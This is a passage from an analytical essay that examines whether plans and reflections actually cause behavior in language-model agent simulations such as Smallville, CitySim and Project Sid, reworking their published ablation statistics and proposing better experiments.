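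The remedy is to test combinations. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) argue in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that, strictly speaking, researchers can infer what each brain region contributes only from every combination of intact and damaged regions. They studied eight regions on each side of the brain, which gives 256 combinations per side. They had only 148 stroke patients, so they used a statistical model to predict most of the results. Observations, plans and reflections have only eight combinations, so a researcher can run them all.

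Defenders of removal can rightly reply that it does establish a causal contribution. The patient H.M. lost the ability to form new memories after surgeons removed parts of his brain, mainly the hippocampus, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* counts this causal link as the main strength of studying damage, but warns that researchers can't rule out every other explanation when they don't control the damage. Someone running a simulation does control what is removed. If the pharmacist is at his counter less often without his plan, and putting filler text in its place doesn't bring him back as often as before, then having the plan helped cause him to be there as often as he was.

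The result shows only that, with this model, this description and these memories, having this plan rather than none raises by 0.10 the probability that he is at the counter at 10. It doesn't show that he would have followed a different plan.

A plan can cause an action even if the agent would have done the same thing without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a gunman who kills someone while a second gunman stands ready to fire if the first doesn't. The first gunman causes the death, even though the victim would have died either way. Similarly, if the program reads "pharmacy counter" from John Lin's schedule and sends him there, the schedule causes him to go, even if his description would otherwise have sent him to the same place.

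When the program enforces a plan, an experimenter who deletes the schedule for the "none" condition has to give the program another way to choose the next action, and explain what it is. The program could prompt the model for a new action every ten minutes, or have the character continue what he was doing. A pharmacist who was at home when the schedule was deleted might go to work under the first rule and stay home under the second, so the same plan could have a small presence effect in one experiment and a large one in the other.

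## What the Smallville evaluation tested

Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days with every component working, then stopped it and interviewed the characters. They withheld records only during the interviews, by limiting what the program could draw on when it generated the answers. The characters had their schedules throughout the two days, so Park and colleagues never had to decide how a character should act without one.

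### The interviews

The researchers wrote 25 interview questions, five in each of five categories. The table gives one question from each category and the gist of a sample answer from Klaus Mueller.

| Category | Question | Klaus's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Who do you live with? | He lives on his own. |
| Memory | Who is running for the election? | He has heard that Sam Moore is considering it. |
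| Plans | What will you be doing at 6 p.m. today? | Working on his research paper at the library. |
| Reactions | Your breakfast is burning! What would you do? | Turn off the stove, then find out what happened. |
| Reflections | What would you get Ayesha Khan for her birthday? | Something that reflects their shared interests, like a book. |

The five questions about plans are all about a particular hour of the day. Klaus answers that he will be getting lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon, working in the library at 6 p.m. and studying for his paper at 10. A stored schedule helps him answer them, but a model told only that Klaus is a student with a research paper to write could have given much the same answers about his evening.

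The program answered each question four times, with different records available:

- observations, plans and reflections (the full design)
- observations and plans
- observations only
- nothing from the memory stream, which Park's team regarded as equivalent to earlier language-model characters

A person wrote the fifth answer. The researchers recruited a different online worker for each of the 25 characters, had the worker watch a replay of the character's life and read its memory stream, and asked for answers in the character's voice. The first author checked each worker's description of a typical weekday and had other workers redo the four sets that were incoherent or out of character. Park and colleagues wanted a basic level of human competence to compare the software with, and didn't claim these answers were the best people could do.

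They then recruited 100 judges through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Each judge watched a replay of one randomly chosen character's life and could read its full memory stream. The judge saw one random question from each category, with the answers from all five conditions, and ranked the conditions from most to least believable. The judges were adults in the United States who spoke fluent English, and 73 were men. The researchers paid them $15 an hour for about half an hour's work.

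The comparison is careful in some respects. Every judge compared all five conditions on the same questions about the same character with the same past, so differences between the conditions can't be due to a dull character or a strict judge.

### From rankings to win rates

A ranking shows which answers a judge preferred, but not by how much. To put the five conditions on one scale, the researchers treated each of the 100 judges' rankings as the result of a game with the conditions as players. They then rated the conditions with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players of similar ability on Xbox Live. TrueSkill is similar to chess's Elo ratings but can handle games with more than two players.

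TrueSkill gives each player two numbers, a best estimate of the player's skill (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ). According to Lee's *TrueSkill* (2018), the documentation for a Python version of the system, a new player starts with a μ of 25 and a σ of 8.33. If one new player beats another, the winner's μ rises to 29.40 and the loser's falls to 20.60. Both players' σ falls to 7.17, because the result gives a little more information about each player's skill.

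After 100 rankings, the five conditions had these ratings:

| Condition | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| Observations only | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No records | 21.21 | 0.70 |

A gap of one or two points means little by itself, but we can convert it into a win rate. TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game, by an amount called β, and that whoever performs better that day wins. The probability that A beats B is then

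P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The default value of β is 25/6, or about 4.17. Park and colleagues don't say which settings they used. Their five ratings average 25.3, close to the default starting value of 25, so the defaults are a reasonable guess.

Access to plans raised the rating from 25.64 to 26.88, a gap of 1.24. Dividing by √(34.72 + 0.46 + 0.48), or 5.97, gives 0.21, and Φ(0.21) is about 0.58. The same calculation for the other steps gives:

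| What the program gains access to | Rating gap | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, starting from no records | 4.43 | 77% |
| Plans, when it already has observations | 1.24 | 58% |
| Reflections, when it already has observations and plans | 3.01 | 69% |
| All three, starting from no records | 8.68 | 93% |

A judge would prefer answers written with access to plans over those written without it about 58 times in 100. Plans made the smallest difference of the three kinds of record. The abstract says all three contribute "critically" to believability, and a review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, repeats that each plays a critical role. That seems fair for observations but hard to justify for plans, because 58 in 100 is only slightly above chance.

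The crowdworkers' result also suggests that being able to read a character's plans does little by itself to improve the answers. The workers had those plans, yet by the same calculation a judge would prefer the model's answers, written from observations alone, about two times in three.

### How firm the numbers are

The researchers separately tested the raw rankings for statistical significance. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups' ranks differ by more than expected by chance, gave H(4) = 150.29 and p < 0.001. They then used Dunn's test to compare each of the ten pairs of conditions, correcting for the number of comparisons. Every pair differed at p < 0.001 except the crowdworkers versus the condition with no records.

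The Kruskal-Wallis test is meant for independent groups, but each judge ranked all five conditions, so Friedman's test would be the usual choice. For complete rankings of five items, we can convert the Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 150.29 to a Friedman statistic of about 120. That is still far larger than chance would plausibly produce, so the conditions did differ overall.

The result for plans is more puzzling. Plans raised the rating by only 1.24 points, and the test reported p < 0.001. Yet it found no significant difference between the crowdworkers and the condition with no records, even though the crowdworkers' rating was 1.74 points higher. If the win rates above are right, access to plans should raise a condition's average rank by about 0.36 of a place. Dunn's test on 100 rankings would then give a p-value of about 0.07, even before any correction. A p-value below 0.001 would require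 a gap of about two thirds of a place.

One possible reason for the mismatch is that TrueSkill processes the rankings in sequence and, by default, gives later ones somewhat more weight to allow for changes in a player's skill, while Dunn's test weights them all equally. The raw rankings would show whether the benefit of plans is closer to one third of a place or two thirds. Either would be much smaller than the combined effect of all the records.

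Park and colleagues report an effect size of d = 8.16, "or eight standard deviations", for that overall difference. This figure is misleadingly large. Cohen's d normally divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual observations, which here would be the variation among judges. The researchers instead used σ, the uncertainty in each TrueSkill rating. With fewer judges, σ would have been larger and the effect size smaller, even if the judges' preferences had been the same.

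The usual formula doesn't produce 8.16 from the printed figures either. It gives 8.68 / √((0.72² + 0.70²)/2), which is about 12.2. Dividing 8.68 by β, the amount by which TrueSkill assumes performances vary, gives a more meaningful figure of 2.1. That is a large effect, and it fits the estimated win rate of 93%, which implies that about 7 in 100 judges would prefer the answers written without records. Hardly any would if the two conditions were eight standard deviations of judges' opinions apart.

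### What the comparison left out

The researchers tested only four of the eight possible combinations of records, and they never withheld plans alone. The 58% applies to characters with observations but no reflections. Plans might matter more or less to characters with both.

Reflections could make plans either less or more useful. If Klaus's records include the conclusion that he is dedicated to his research, the model can guess that he will be in the library at 6 p.m., and the plan adds little. But a plan to meet Ayesha might produce a much better answer when the model also has a reflection about why Klaus enjoys talking to her. The evaluation had no condition with observations and reflections but no plans, which would have been the most natural test of whether planning matters to the complete design.

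The researchers also published only one rating for each condition, combining all five kinds of question. A schedule should help with "What will you be doing at 10 p.m.?" and be nearly useless for "You see fire on the street. What would you do?", so plans may have made a large difference to one category and none to the others. The researchers gave examples of answers that improved because of observations and reflections, but none that improved because of a plan. Without her observations, Abigail Chen denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel. Maria Lopez couldn't think of a birthday present for Wolfgang Schulz without her reflections, but with them she suggested books or software for composing music.

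Withholding the plans didn't remove all the information in them, either, because every condition used the history of the same run, in which the schedules had worked normally. Suppose Klaus's schedule sent him to the library on both afternoons. The program would have recorded him there, and he could still draw on those observations after the researchers blocked access to the schedule. If asked where he would be at 6 p.m., he could answer from what he had done the day before. The comparison therefore measures what the text of a plan adds when the agent already has a record of carrying out plans.

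Park and colleagues decided against running the town again for each version because the runs would diverge into different states that would be hard to compare. They argue that their results probably understate the true differences, since a character that had really lived without plans would have followed a different path. That seems right for the effects of plans that are recorded in the characters' observations. If Klaus had eaten lunch three times, for example, he would have remembered all three lunches and could have talked about them.

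But the design could also exaggerate the benefit of plans. The judges could read the character's whole memory stream, including the plans that the program wasn't allowed to use. If the schedule had Klaus in the library at 6 p.m. and the answer put him at the cafe, a judge could check the schedule and mark the answer down. If the town had run without schedules, the judge would have had no schedule to check, and the same answer might have seemed believable. We don't know how many judges checked, so it isn't clear which bias was larger.

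The worry about diverging runs is real. In *IMPACT* (2026), a simulation of a household in ancient Pompeii, the researchers reran the whole simulation with parts disabled. When they removed the agents' ability to prompt one another, the sequence of events never finished, and they left those versions out of their evaluation. They still got complete runs after disabling the component that planned around social milestones, so the problem doesn't rule out rerunning a simulation with parts disabled.

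Researchers can also compare runs that have diverged, if they measure general features of behavior rather than matching individual events. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 60-day simulation from its own system with four simpler ones, in which a language model wrote the characters' actions directly, and measured how often characters nearly repeated an action. The same measure could show whether characters without schedules really eat lunch repeatedly. When researchers test the effect of a plan, some of the divergence between runs is the effect they want to measure.

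### Answers are not actions

The judges ranked the characters' answers to questions. Even the questions about reactions asked only what a character would do. This is a little surprising, because users could trigger events in the town and watch the characters react. When a user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes her breakfast again. The researchers could have repeated such events with and without plans and compared what the characters did, but they used this feature only as a demonstration.

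Some of the differences among the original conditions may also reflect how well the interview procedure selected and compressed each set of records. The procedure retrieved a limited set of records, summarized them and gave the model the summary. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, adapted the original software for their own experiment and found that this procedure often left out critical information. They instead gave the model up to 1,000 unsummarized records and report substantially more accurate answers.

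The biggest gap is that the evaluation didn't test whether schedules control what the characters do. The interviews didn't use the part of the software that reads a schedule to choose the next action. They tested plans only as advisory text that a search might find and place in the model's prompt, and no action followed. The rankings could have been exactly the same whether the schedules controlled every step the characters took or none of them.

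The researchers also didn't give any character a plan with different contents, so the experiment can't show whether a plan's contents affect even the answers. It does support the narrower causal claim that judges preferred the program's answers somewhat more often when it could use plan text in addition to observations.

### The party and the election

The researchers tracked how two pieces of news spread over the two days. At the start, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party. By the end, 8 of the 25 characters knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party, counting Sam and Isabella. The researchers asked every character about the news, then searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had heard it. None of the characters who said they knew had made it up.

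The share of possible pairs in which both characters knew of each other also rose, from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222 in a town of 25. Maria, whose description includes a crush on Klaus, helped Isabella decorate the cafe and invited Klaus to come with her. Both were among the five guests who came at 5 p.m. on February 14.

Isabella's invitation reached twelve characters, and seven of them stayed away. In interviews with the researchers, three mentioned other commitments. Rajiv, a painter, said he was busy with an upcoming show. The other four expressed interest in the party but, as Park and colleagues put it, "did not plan to come on the day".

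These four agents had heard about the party and sounded interested, but didn't go. They are the study's most informative cases for understanding what plans do. If the party wasn't in their schedules for that day, their absence is what we would expect from software in which agents act on their schedules and not on interest alone.

The way the software retrieves records could explain this. When an interviewer asks about the party, the program searches for records about it, so the invitation is likely to reach the prompt and the model can write an enthusiastic answer. But the invitation may be missing from the prompt that produces the morning's plan. A character could then express enthusiasm about the party whenever someone asked and still have homework scheduled for that evening.

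This retrieval could be incomplete. When Tom Moreno was asked about the party in his interview, he was unsure whether there was one, but remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there, "if one is happening!" The program had retrieved a record of what he planned to do at the party but not the record of hearing about it.

The four absentees also give reason for caution about the interview study. Their answers did not match their actions, in the same town and after the same two days, so a judge who read only the answers would have had a poor idea of where they spent the evening.

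The four cases are weak evidence, though, that missing plans kept these characters from attending. The phrase "did not plan to come" might mean that the schedule had no entry for the party, or only that the character gave no sign of intending to go. We also don't know whether all five guests had the party on their schedules. If one of them had gone to the cafe just for a coffee, it would no longer be true that only characters who planned to attend did so.

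Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the plan caused the absence, because both could have a common cause. If the program failed to retrieve an invitation in the morning, it might have failed again at 5 p.m. Rajiv is also a painter with a show coming up, which could explain both a schedule full of painting and his absence from the party.

The characters' interest in the party may have meant little, because they might well have expressed interest in any party they were asked about. The researchers noticed that their characters were overly agreeable, which they attribute to how OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions. Isabella, for example, rarely said no to suggestions for her party, even ones that didn't suit her, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event.

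To find out, someone could take a saved copy of the town from early on February 14, add the party to the four agents' schedules, and replace it with another activity in the guests' schedules. If the four then went to the cafe and the guests went elsewhere, that would show that the plans caused the change in who attended.

### What one run can show

The original Smallville simulation ran once, with no second version for comparison. Choi and colleagues later ran an adapted Smallville several times with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, which gives some idea of how much chance affects the results. In three ordinary runs, 8, 6 and 8 guests came to the party, and 13, 12 and 13 characters knew about it shortly before it began. These counts are fairly steady and not far from the original ones.

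The guest lists varied more. Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam came to all three parties. Six other characters came to some but not all of them, such as Eddy, who came to two, and Wolfgang, who came to one. So a character's absence from a single party may have no explanation that would apply in another run, and there were only four absentees to explain.

These later runs also included a comparison that the original lacked. Each pair of simulations shared the same February 13. That night, in one simulation of each pair, every character read a news article about a swine flu epidemic before the program planned the next day. Party attendance fell to 1, 2 and 1 in the three runs with the news. Maria had planned to go, and she did when there was no news, but in the first run with the news she stayed home to study physics.

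The experiment shows convincingly that the news changed what the characters did, but it can't show how much of that change happened because their plans changed. The model was instructed to update the characters' thoughts and emotions, their plans and their general status all at once, and any of these could have kept Maria at home. In two of the three flu runs, Isabella postponed the party, so there was no party to attend.

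In the first run, the researchers also tried an article about type 2 diabetes, which isn't infectious, and seven guests came. This makes it less likely that just any alarming article would have emptied the cafe, but it doesn't separate the effect of plans from the effect of feelings either.

Three pairs of runs are enough to notice a drop from around seven guests to one, but smaller effects need many more. If a plan changed the decision of one guest in ten, a single Valentine's Day party would not show it. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran 30 simulations of a technology forum with identical settings and different random seeds, because a single run gives no measure of uncertainty.

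The party totals are weak evidence about planning in any case, because a simulation without daily plans produced similar ones. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) modelled the characters with two simple rules, one for the chance of telling an acquaintance about the party and one for the chance of attending. He fitted both rules to decisions by a language model, DeepSeek, and ran them for two simulated days on an invented network of 25 characters. When each character had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 characters heard about the party and 4.5 attended, close to the original 13 and 5.

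Itkin had to guess who knew whom, and his results depend on that guess. With four acquaintances each, only about 7 characters heard the news, and with ten, about 19 did. Although his model therefore doesn't show how the news spread in Smallville, it does show that gossip and a simple yes-or-no decision can produce totals like Smallville's, so those totals are no evidence that the characters needed plans.

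### An order to run for mayor

One episode in the paper comes closer to testing whether text in the software can determine what a character does. A user, speaking as John Lin's "inner voice", tells him that he is going to run against Sam in the election. John decides to run and tells his wife and son.

The user chose the content of the instruction, and John's character description gives little reason to expect it. He likes discussing local politics, but he also thinks Sam is a kind man. In another example, a user posing as a reporter asks John about the election, and he replies that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. The instruction therefore went against what John would probably have done, and he followed it. If his description alone had determined his actions, he would have gone on supporting Sam.

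However, the conversation with the reporter isn't a proper control. In another printed conversation, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks he is out of touch. The examples may come from different runs, or the characters may have changed their views between conversations. A fair comparison would start two copies of the town from the same moment and give the order in only one.

The order also wasn't a plan, and this model was already inclined to cooperate, so John might have obeyed whether or not the program ever put a campaign on his schedule. Park and colleagues report that he decided to run and talked about it, but not whether he spent any of the following day campaigning.

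To make the episode a test of plans, an experimenter would leave out the inner voice and write the campaigning into John's schedule.

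## Removing components in later and larger simulations

Researchers who built on Smallville have often tested their own designs by removing parts of them. Park and colleagues withheld records only during interviews, but most of these later experiments ran the simulation without the removed part. In some, a judge then rated how human the agents seemed. In others, the researchers counted the agents' actions, which is better evidence about whether plans cause them.

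### A simulated Tokyo

*CitySim* simulates 1,000 agents in the Tokyo area, run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its planner is *recursive*, meaning it goes back over the same day several times. It adds meals, washing and errands between the fixed hours of sleep and work, and splits a gap when an activity fills only part of it. The planner leaves leisure time blank until that time arrives.

Four other components influence what an agent does. The *persona* gives its age, job, home, personality and habits. *Needs* are scores for hunger, energy, safety and social contact that fall during the day, and a low enough score can interrupt the plan. *Beliefs* are ratings of places for price, atmosphere, convenience and satisfaction. The software updates them after each visit and uses them to choose destinations. The model writes *long-term goals* from the agent's finances, contacts and recent activities,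 and revises them every month or after a big change such as a new job. A plan in CitySim controls less of an agent's behavior than a Smallville schedule does, because a hungry agent can abandon it and part of the day is unplanned.

The researchers removed the five components one at a time and had GPT-4o rate the results from 1 to 5 for how human they seemed:

| Version | Activity | Dialogue | Mobility | Reaction to events |
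|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 4.37 | 4.23 | 4.14 | 4.09 |
| No recursive planning | 3.72 | 3.85 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| No needs | 3.55 | 3.82 | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| No beliefs | 3.85 | 3.92 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| No long-term goals | 3.80 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.70 |
| No persona | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.72 | 3.58 |

Without recursive planning, the activity score falls by 0.65, the largest drop of the four scores. We would expect this if the plan mainly organized the agent's day. But the dialogue score also falls, by 0.38, although a timetable has little to do with how someone talks. Mobility falls by 0.34, the smallest drop, even though *CitySim* names activity and mobility as the scores that fall most.

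Each removal lowers all of the scores. Agents without beliefs about shops and parks score lower on conversation, and agents without long-term goals score lower on reacting to events. These results are consistent with plans having a specific role, but equally consistent with a general loss of quality.

The sizes of the drops also suggest that the components' effects overlap. If each drop in the activity column were one component's separate effect, removing all five components would take the score from 4.37 to 1.04, almost the bottom of the scale. A language model with no extra components would probably do better than that at describing an ordinary day.

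A comparison with AgentSociety, a 2025 platform for simulating large populations, suggests the same thing. According to *CitySim*, AgentSociety has no evolving long-term goals, yet GPT-4o gave it 4.02 for activity, while CitySim with its goals removed got 3.80. The two systems differ in other ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of goals. Still, removing a component from a system built around it may do more harm than building the system without it, much as a brain injury can disrupt regions that look intact.

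The same problem makes the planning result hard to interpret. The researchers don't explain how the agents chose their activities without the recursive planner. If the rest of the software was built to use a list of time blocks and received something cruder, the lower scores may be due more to the replacement than to the loss of planning.

Removing the needs lowers all four scores more than removing the planner does. The differences are small, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact order, but nothing in the table suggests that planning matters more than the other components.

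Another concern is that GPT-4o was rating the output of a smaller model from the same family. The CitySim researchers acknowledge that language models tend to favor text in their own style. They cite earlier work in which model and human ratings agreed well, but such agreement isn't reliable. Yu and colleagues had both a language model and people judge whether an agent in a household simulation had completed its tasks. For the original version of the software, the model counted 87% of the tasks as completed and the people counted 42.6%.

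CitySim compares the agents' use of time with Japan's national survey and their trips per hour with travel data, but only for the complete system and its competitors. Counting trips with the planner removed would have shown whether the morning commute disappeared.

### Occupations and taxes in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the company Altera, describes agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Each agent has about ten modules that run at the same time but at different speeds, so the agent can respond to a threat while a slower module works out its goals.

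This arrangement allows an agent's actions to contradict its words. In the report's example, an agent called Abby is asked for a pickaxe, and her speech module produces the reply "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her exploring. To prevent this, the designers added a *Cognitive Controller*, which receives selected information about the agent, makes one high-level decision and passes it to the other modules, especially those that produce speech.

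Removing the controller would have been a useful experiment, because any increase in broken promises would show how much the agreement between agents' words and actions depended on the controller. However, the stripped-down version used for comparison still has the controller, along with memory and the module that carries out actions, so comparisons with it can't show what the controller does.

The researchers removed the social modules, which track what other agents want and feel. They put 30 agents with the same personality in one village for 20 minutes and gave them the same goal of surviving and building an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent generated a new goal based on what the others seemed to be doing. With the social modules, the agents settled into lasting and varied occupations, such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith. Without them, the agents' roles were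 similar and kept changing.

The researchers identified occupations by having GPT-4o read each agent's stated goals, so a "farmer" was an agent whose recent goals were about farming. The social modules supply information for writing those goals. The experiment therefore shows that removing the modules changes the agents' goals, but it doesn't directly show a change in what the agents did.

In a separate count of actions from simulations with the social modules, farmers mostly gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and guards made fences. The report concludes that "roles strongly determined agent actions". All the agents had the same personality, so their character descriptions can't be a common cause of the goals and the actions.

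Another explanation is that being near the farm might have led an agent both to write farming goals and to gather seeds. Gathering seeds could also have led to the goals, since an agent that has spent ten minutes doing it is likely to produce more goals about farming. To rule out these explanations, someone would have to change a farmer's goals to mining goals and see whether it went to the mine.

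Another experiment in the report comes closer to this kind of test, although it involved laws rather than plans. Twenty-five agents lived under a constitution that required them to put 20% of their possessions in a community chest at regular intervals, and they paid 20% on average. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxes. Halfway through, the 25 voted on amendments. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and the average payment fell to 9%.

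By itself, this could mean that the campaign persuaded agents to pay less whatever the constitution said. So the researchers ran the simulation again with a constitution that stayed the same regardless of the agents' feedback, and payments did not change. The changes to the constitution therefore affected what agents paid. When the constitution could change, payments rose after pro-tax campaigns and fell after anti-tax ones.

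This is a content effect of a written rule on behavior, and it shows that a text the agents' software merely makes available can control a quantity fairly precisely. But a tax law is a favorable case, because it states a number, a signal marks when to pay, and nothing in an agent's character would lead it to give away exactly a fifth of its possessions. A plan to have lunch at noon competes with much stronger habits in the model.

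### When the outcome is what agents do

Planning makes a large difference in a simulation where goals take a long time to reach. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial society in which agents have to eat and rest, need several materials to make anything, and need enough education to enter better occupations. Each trade changes the price for everyone else.

Their planner splits a long-term goal into branches, such as personal development, production and trade, and splits each branch into smaller tasks. In each cycle, it picks the task that best suits the agent's current health, money and surroundings and turns it into a series of actions. Another component then tests the actions against the rules of the world and repairs any that wouldn't work, so one blocked step doesn't ruin the whole plan.

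The public version had tens of thousands of agents, but the researchers tested the planner in separate experiments with 80 agents per version. On complex tasks with several objectives, splitting up the goal raised the agents' gain in education by 14.51 points. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.77. This is the chance that a random agent that split up its goal outscores a random agent that didn't, minus the chance of the reverse. If there were no ties, the first agent would score higher in nearly nine of every ten pairings.

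The education score is part of the game, so no judge had to decide whether the agents seemed studious. The result is also much clearer than anything in the CitySim table, and I think the type of task explains much of the difference. An agent can choose a sensible lunch without a plan, but without one it may never study enough to qualify for a job. Simulations of ordinary routines could therefore easily underestimate what planning contributes.

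The experiment still measures the effect of having a planner. The planner may have helped because its plans directed agents to study, or because it gave them a better way to weigh study against food and trade. Replacing education with production in an agent's plan, without changing its long-term goal, would help separate these two explanations.

*From Narrative to Action* includes a test that is close to a swap. Normally, the model writes a diary-like story about an agent's day, and a second request turns the story into a timetable. In one version, the researchers replaced this with a random plan. They compared the agents' movements with travel diaries from residents of Guangzhou, using four measures and an overall score where 1 is a perfect match.

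The score fell from 0.672 to 0.552. The biggest change was in how many different places agents visited in a day. The difference between the simulated and real distributions of this number rose from 0.386 to 0.698, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. How widely agents ranged across the city hardly changed.

The agents had a plan in both versions, so merely having one can't explain the difference. They could also depart from it. After each activity, the software had the model reconsider what to do next, with a probability from 0.2 for retired people to 0.7 for business owners. Evidently this didn't turn the random plans back into normal days.

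When agents followed their schedules rigidly instead of reconsidering them, the overall realism score was 0.668, hardly different from the score with reconsidering. These agents matched the diaries better in the number of places they visited, but worse in how widely they ranged.

I find this more informative about plans than the CitySim ratings, because it concerns where agents went and compares different plans. But the researchers measured how closely the whole population resembled real people, not whether each agent followed its own plan. A random plan may also be so odd that it disrupts the model's later choices, which would reduce the resemblance even if the agent ignored most of the plan. Comparing several sensible plans that send the same agent to different places would avoid that problem.

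Goals that last for weeks also seem to matter. Gong and colleagues saved their simulation of ten characters after 60 days, then ran the next 14 days twice, once with the complete system and once without the ability to create new multi-day goals. Both runs started from the same saved point, so earlier differences in the characters' lives can't explain the results.

Without new goals, characters had no active project in 30% of their time slots in the last week, against 1% in the complete system. This follows partly from the design, since characters finish their old goals and can't replace them. More interestingly, new series of related actions had an average length of 2.0, against 8.7 in the complete system. A character called Mei went from arranging cover for people's breaks to taking one break after another.

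Meanwhile, a language model's rating of how well the characters' behavior followed from their past experience rose from 53.6 to 58.5 out of 100. The researchers ran each version only once, so the rise could be chance. But it makes sense that a character who keeps taking breaks would seem consistent. If the researchers had relied on this rating alone, they might have concluded that the characters were better off without new goals.

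Gong and colleagues removed only the creation of these longer goals. The characters could still make short plans, such as revising part of a paper the next day, so the experiment doesn't show what those plans do.

The clearest behavioral result on reflections comes from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies self-interested agents that gossip about one another. The agents play a donation game, in which a player can give something up to benefit someone else. One experiment removed the agents' reflective memory, leaving them with their current observations and the messages they had received.

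The result depended on the model. Agents run by o4-mini or the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 still cooperated nearly 100% of the time, and those run by four other models stayed above 90%. Agents run by Kimi-K2 or Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating altogether. The researchers conclude that gossip is the main cause of cooperation and that reflection helps models with weaker reasoning.

The second part of that conclusion doesn't fit the results well, because GPT-4o-mini was one of the models that stayed above 90%, and it isn't known for its reasoning. Whatever the explanation, the same component was nearly useless with some models and essential with others. Smallville ran on GPT-3.5, so the large benefit of reflections in its interviews may not carry over to a newer model. The same could be true of plans.

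### What happens to plans as populations grow

Smallville had 25 characters, and it was expensive to have a language model write and revise a detailed daily plan for each of them. The cost per character has fallen but still matters. Gong and colleagues estimate that a week with ten characters cost $102.69 in Concordia, an established framework for such simulations, and $6.83 in their own system. If costs rose in proportion to the population, a week with a million characters would cost about $10 million in Concordia and $680,000 in their system.

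City simulations tend to keep a schedule because they have to track where people are at different times, but the model doesn't have to write all of it in advance. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) is a successor to CitySim with 3,000 agents. As in CitySim, the software schedules sleep, work and meals in advance and leaves the remaining time free. When a free block begins, the model now generates an *intention*, such as running errands near the station or finding a cheap meal before going home. The intention can include an area and an expected duration, and it lasts over several actions until the agent completes, revises or replaces it.

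An intention of this kind is a small plan that the model writes just before the agent acts. It can keep an agent from switching between unrelated activities, but nothing written in the morning determines how the agent spends its free evening. A test that changed only the morning's plan would miss much of the planning in such a system.

Reflection is also more practical in CityReal. In Smallville, a typical reflection was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. At the end of a CityReal day, the model looks for habits and preferences that should affect later choices, such as choosing quiet restaurants after work or leaving early to avoid congestion. Each one includes when it applies and what it implies for future behavior. This ties reflections more directly to action, although the software still has to retrieve them and the model has to use them.

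Besides plans, CityReal's population gets some of its realism from short texts that the researchers add to the agents' prompts. They adjust these texts until the population's behavior comes closer to real statistics. The texts may describe only tendencies, and the software rejects any that contain clock times or words such as "always". Bougie and colleagues credit the scheduling of fixed duties for the realistic rush hours. That is plausible, but agents with office jobs might well have traveled at those hours without a written schedule.

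Many large simulations are used to study something other than daily routines. Researchers have used AgentSociety, the platform for both CitySim and *From Narrative to Action*, to study political polarization and responses to policy. Its agents do have daily routines, which Bougie and colleagues call more rigid and repetitive than those of their own agents.

OASIS (2024) simulates social media with up to a million agents. Its agents decide how to respond to posts, and a timetable would mainly affect when they were online. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Park, Zou and colleagues, uses the name "generative agents" for something quite different from the residents of Smallville. According to Gong and colleagues, it builds agents from real people's interviews and surveys and tests whether they give the same answers as those people in surveys and economic games. Answering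 a survey doesn't require a daily plan, so success at this task can't show whether plans cause actions.

*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes the trend further. It presents software that turns a written request into a working simulation, and reports 13 simulations with a total of 25 million agents, run with an add-on that reduces the number of model calls. In the largest, 5 million agents changed their electricity use in response to a heatwave. Others simulated whether people would attend cancer screening or leave home after a wildfire warning.

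The software builds all its simulations from 26 basic operations. These can store a memory, send a message or schedule an event, but none is specifically for writing a daily plan or a reflection. Someone could assemble either from the existing operations, but would have little reason to do so for a simulation about cancer screening.

When agents have no plans, their descriptions have to account for more of what they do. In a simulation of the 2026 Scottish Parliament election, He and colleagues tested this by giving each of the 73 constituencies agents based on its own census data and, in a second version, shuffling the same agents' descriptions among constituencies. Shuffling raised the average error in the parties' vote shares from 9.05 to 16.90 percentage points.

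Both versions used the same descriptions, so the second lacked only the match between people and places. Researchers could do the same with plans by giving each agent in a town another agent's schedule for the day. That would keep the number, length and style of the plans the same across the population, and it would take little work compared with building another simulation.

The largest population figures in this literature can mislead readers about planning. *CitySim* reports tests with up to a million agents, in which the average time per simulation step rose from 0.009 seconds for 1,000 agents to 0.183 seconds for a million. The tests repeatedly read and set agents' data, with 999 requests of one kind for every one of the other. These figures measure how fast the software runs and don't show a million agents writing or following plans.

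### Reusing plans and doing without them

If an agent is believable only when its plan is newly written, then replacing the plan with something that takes less computation should make the agent less believable. Two designs are relevant to this prediction, and they replace different things.

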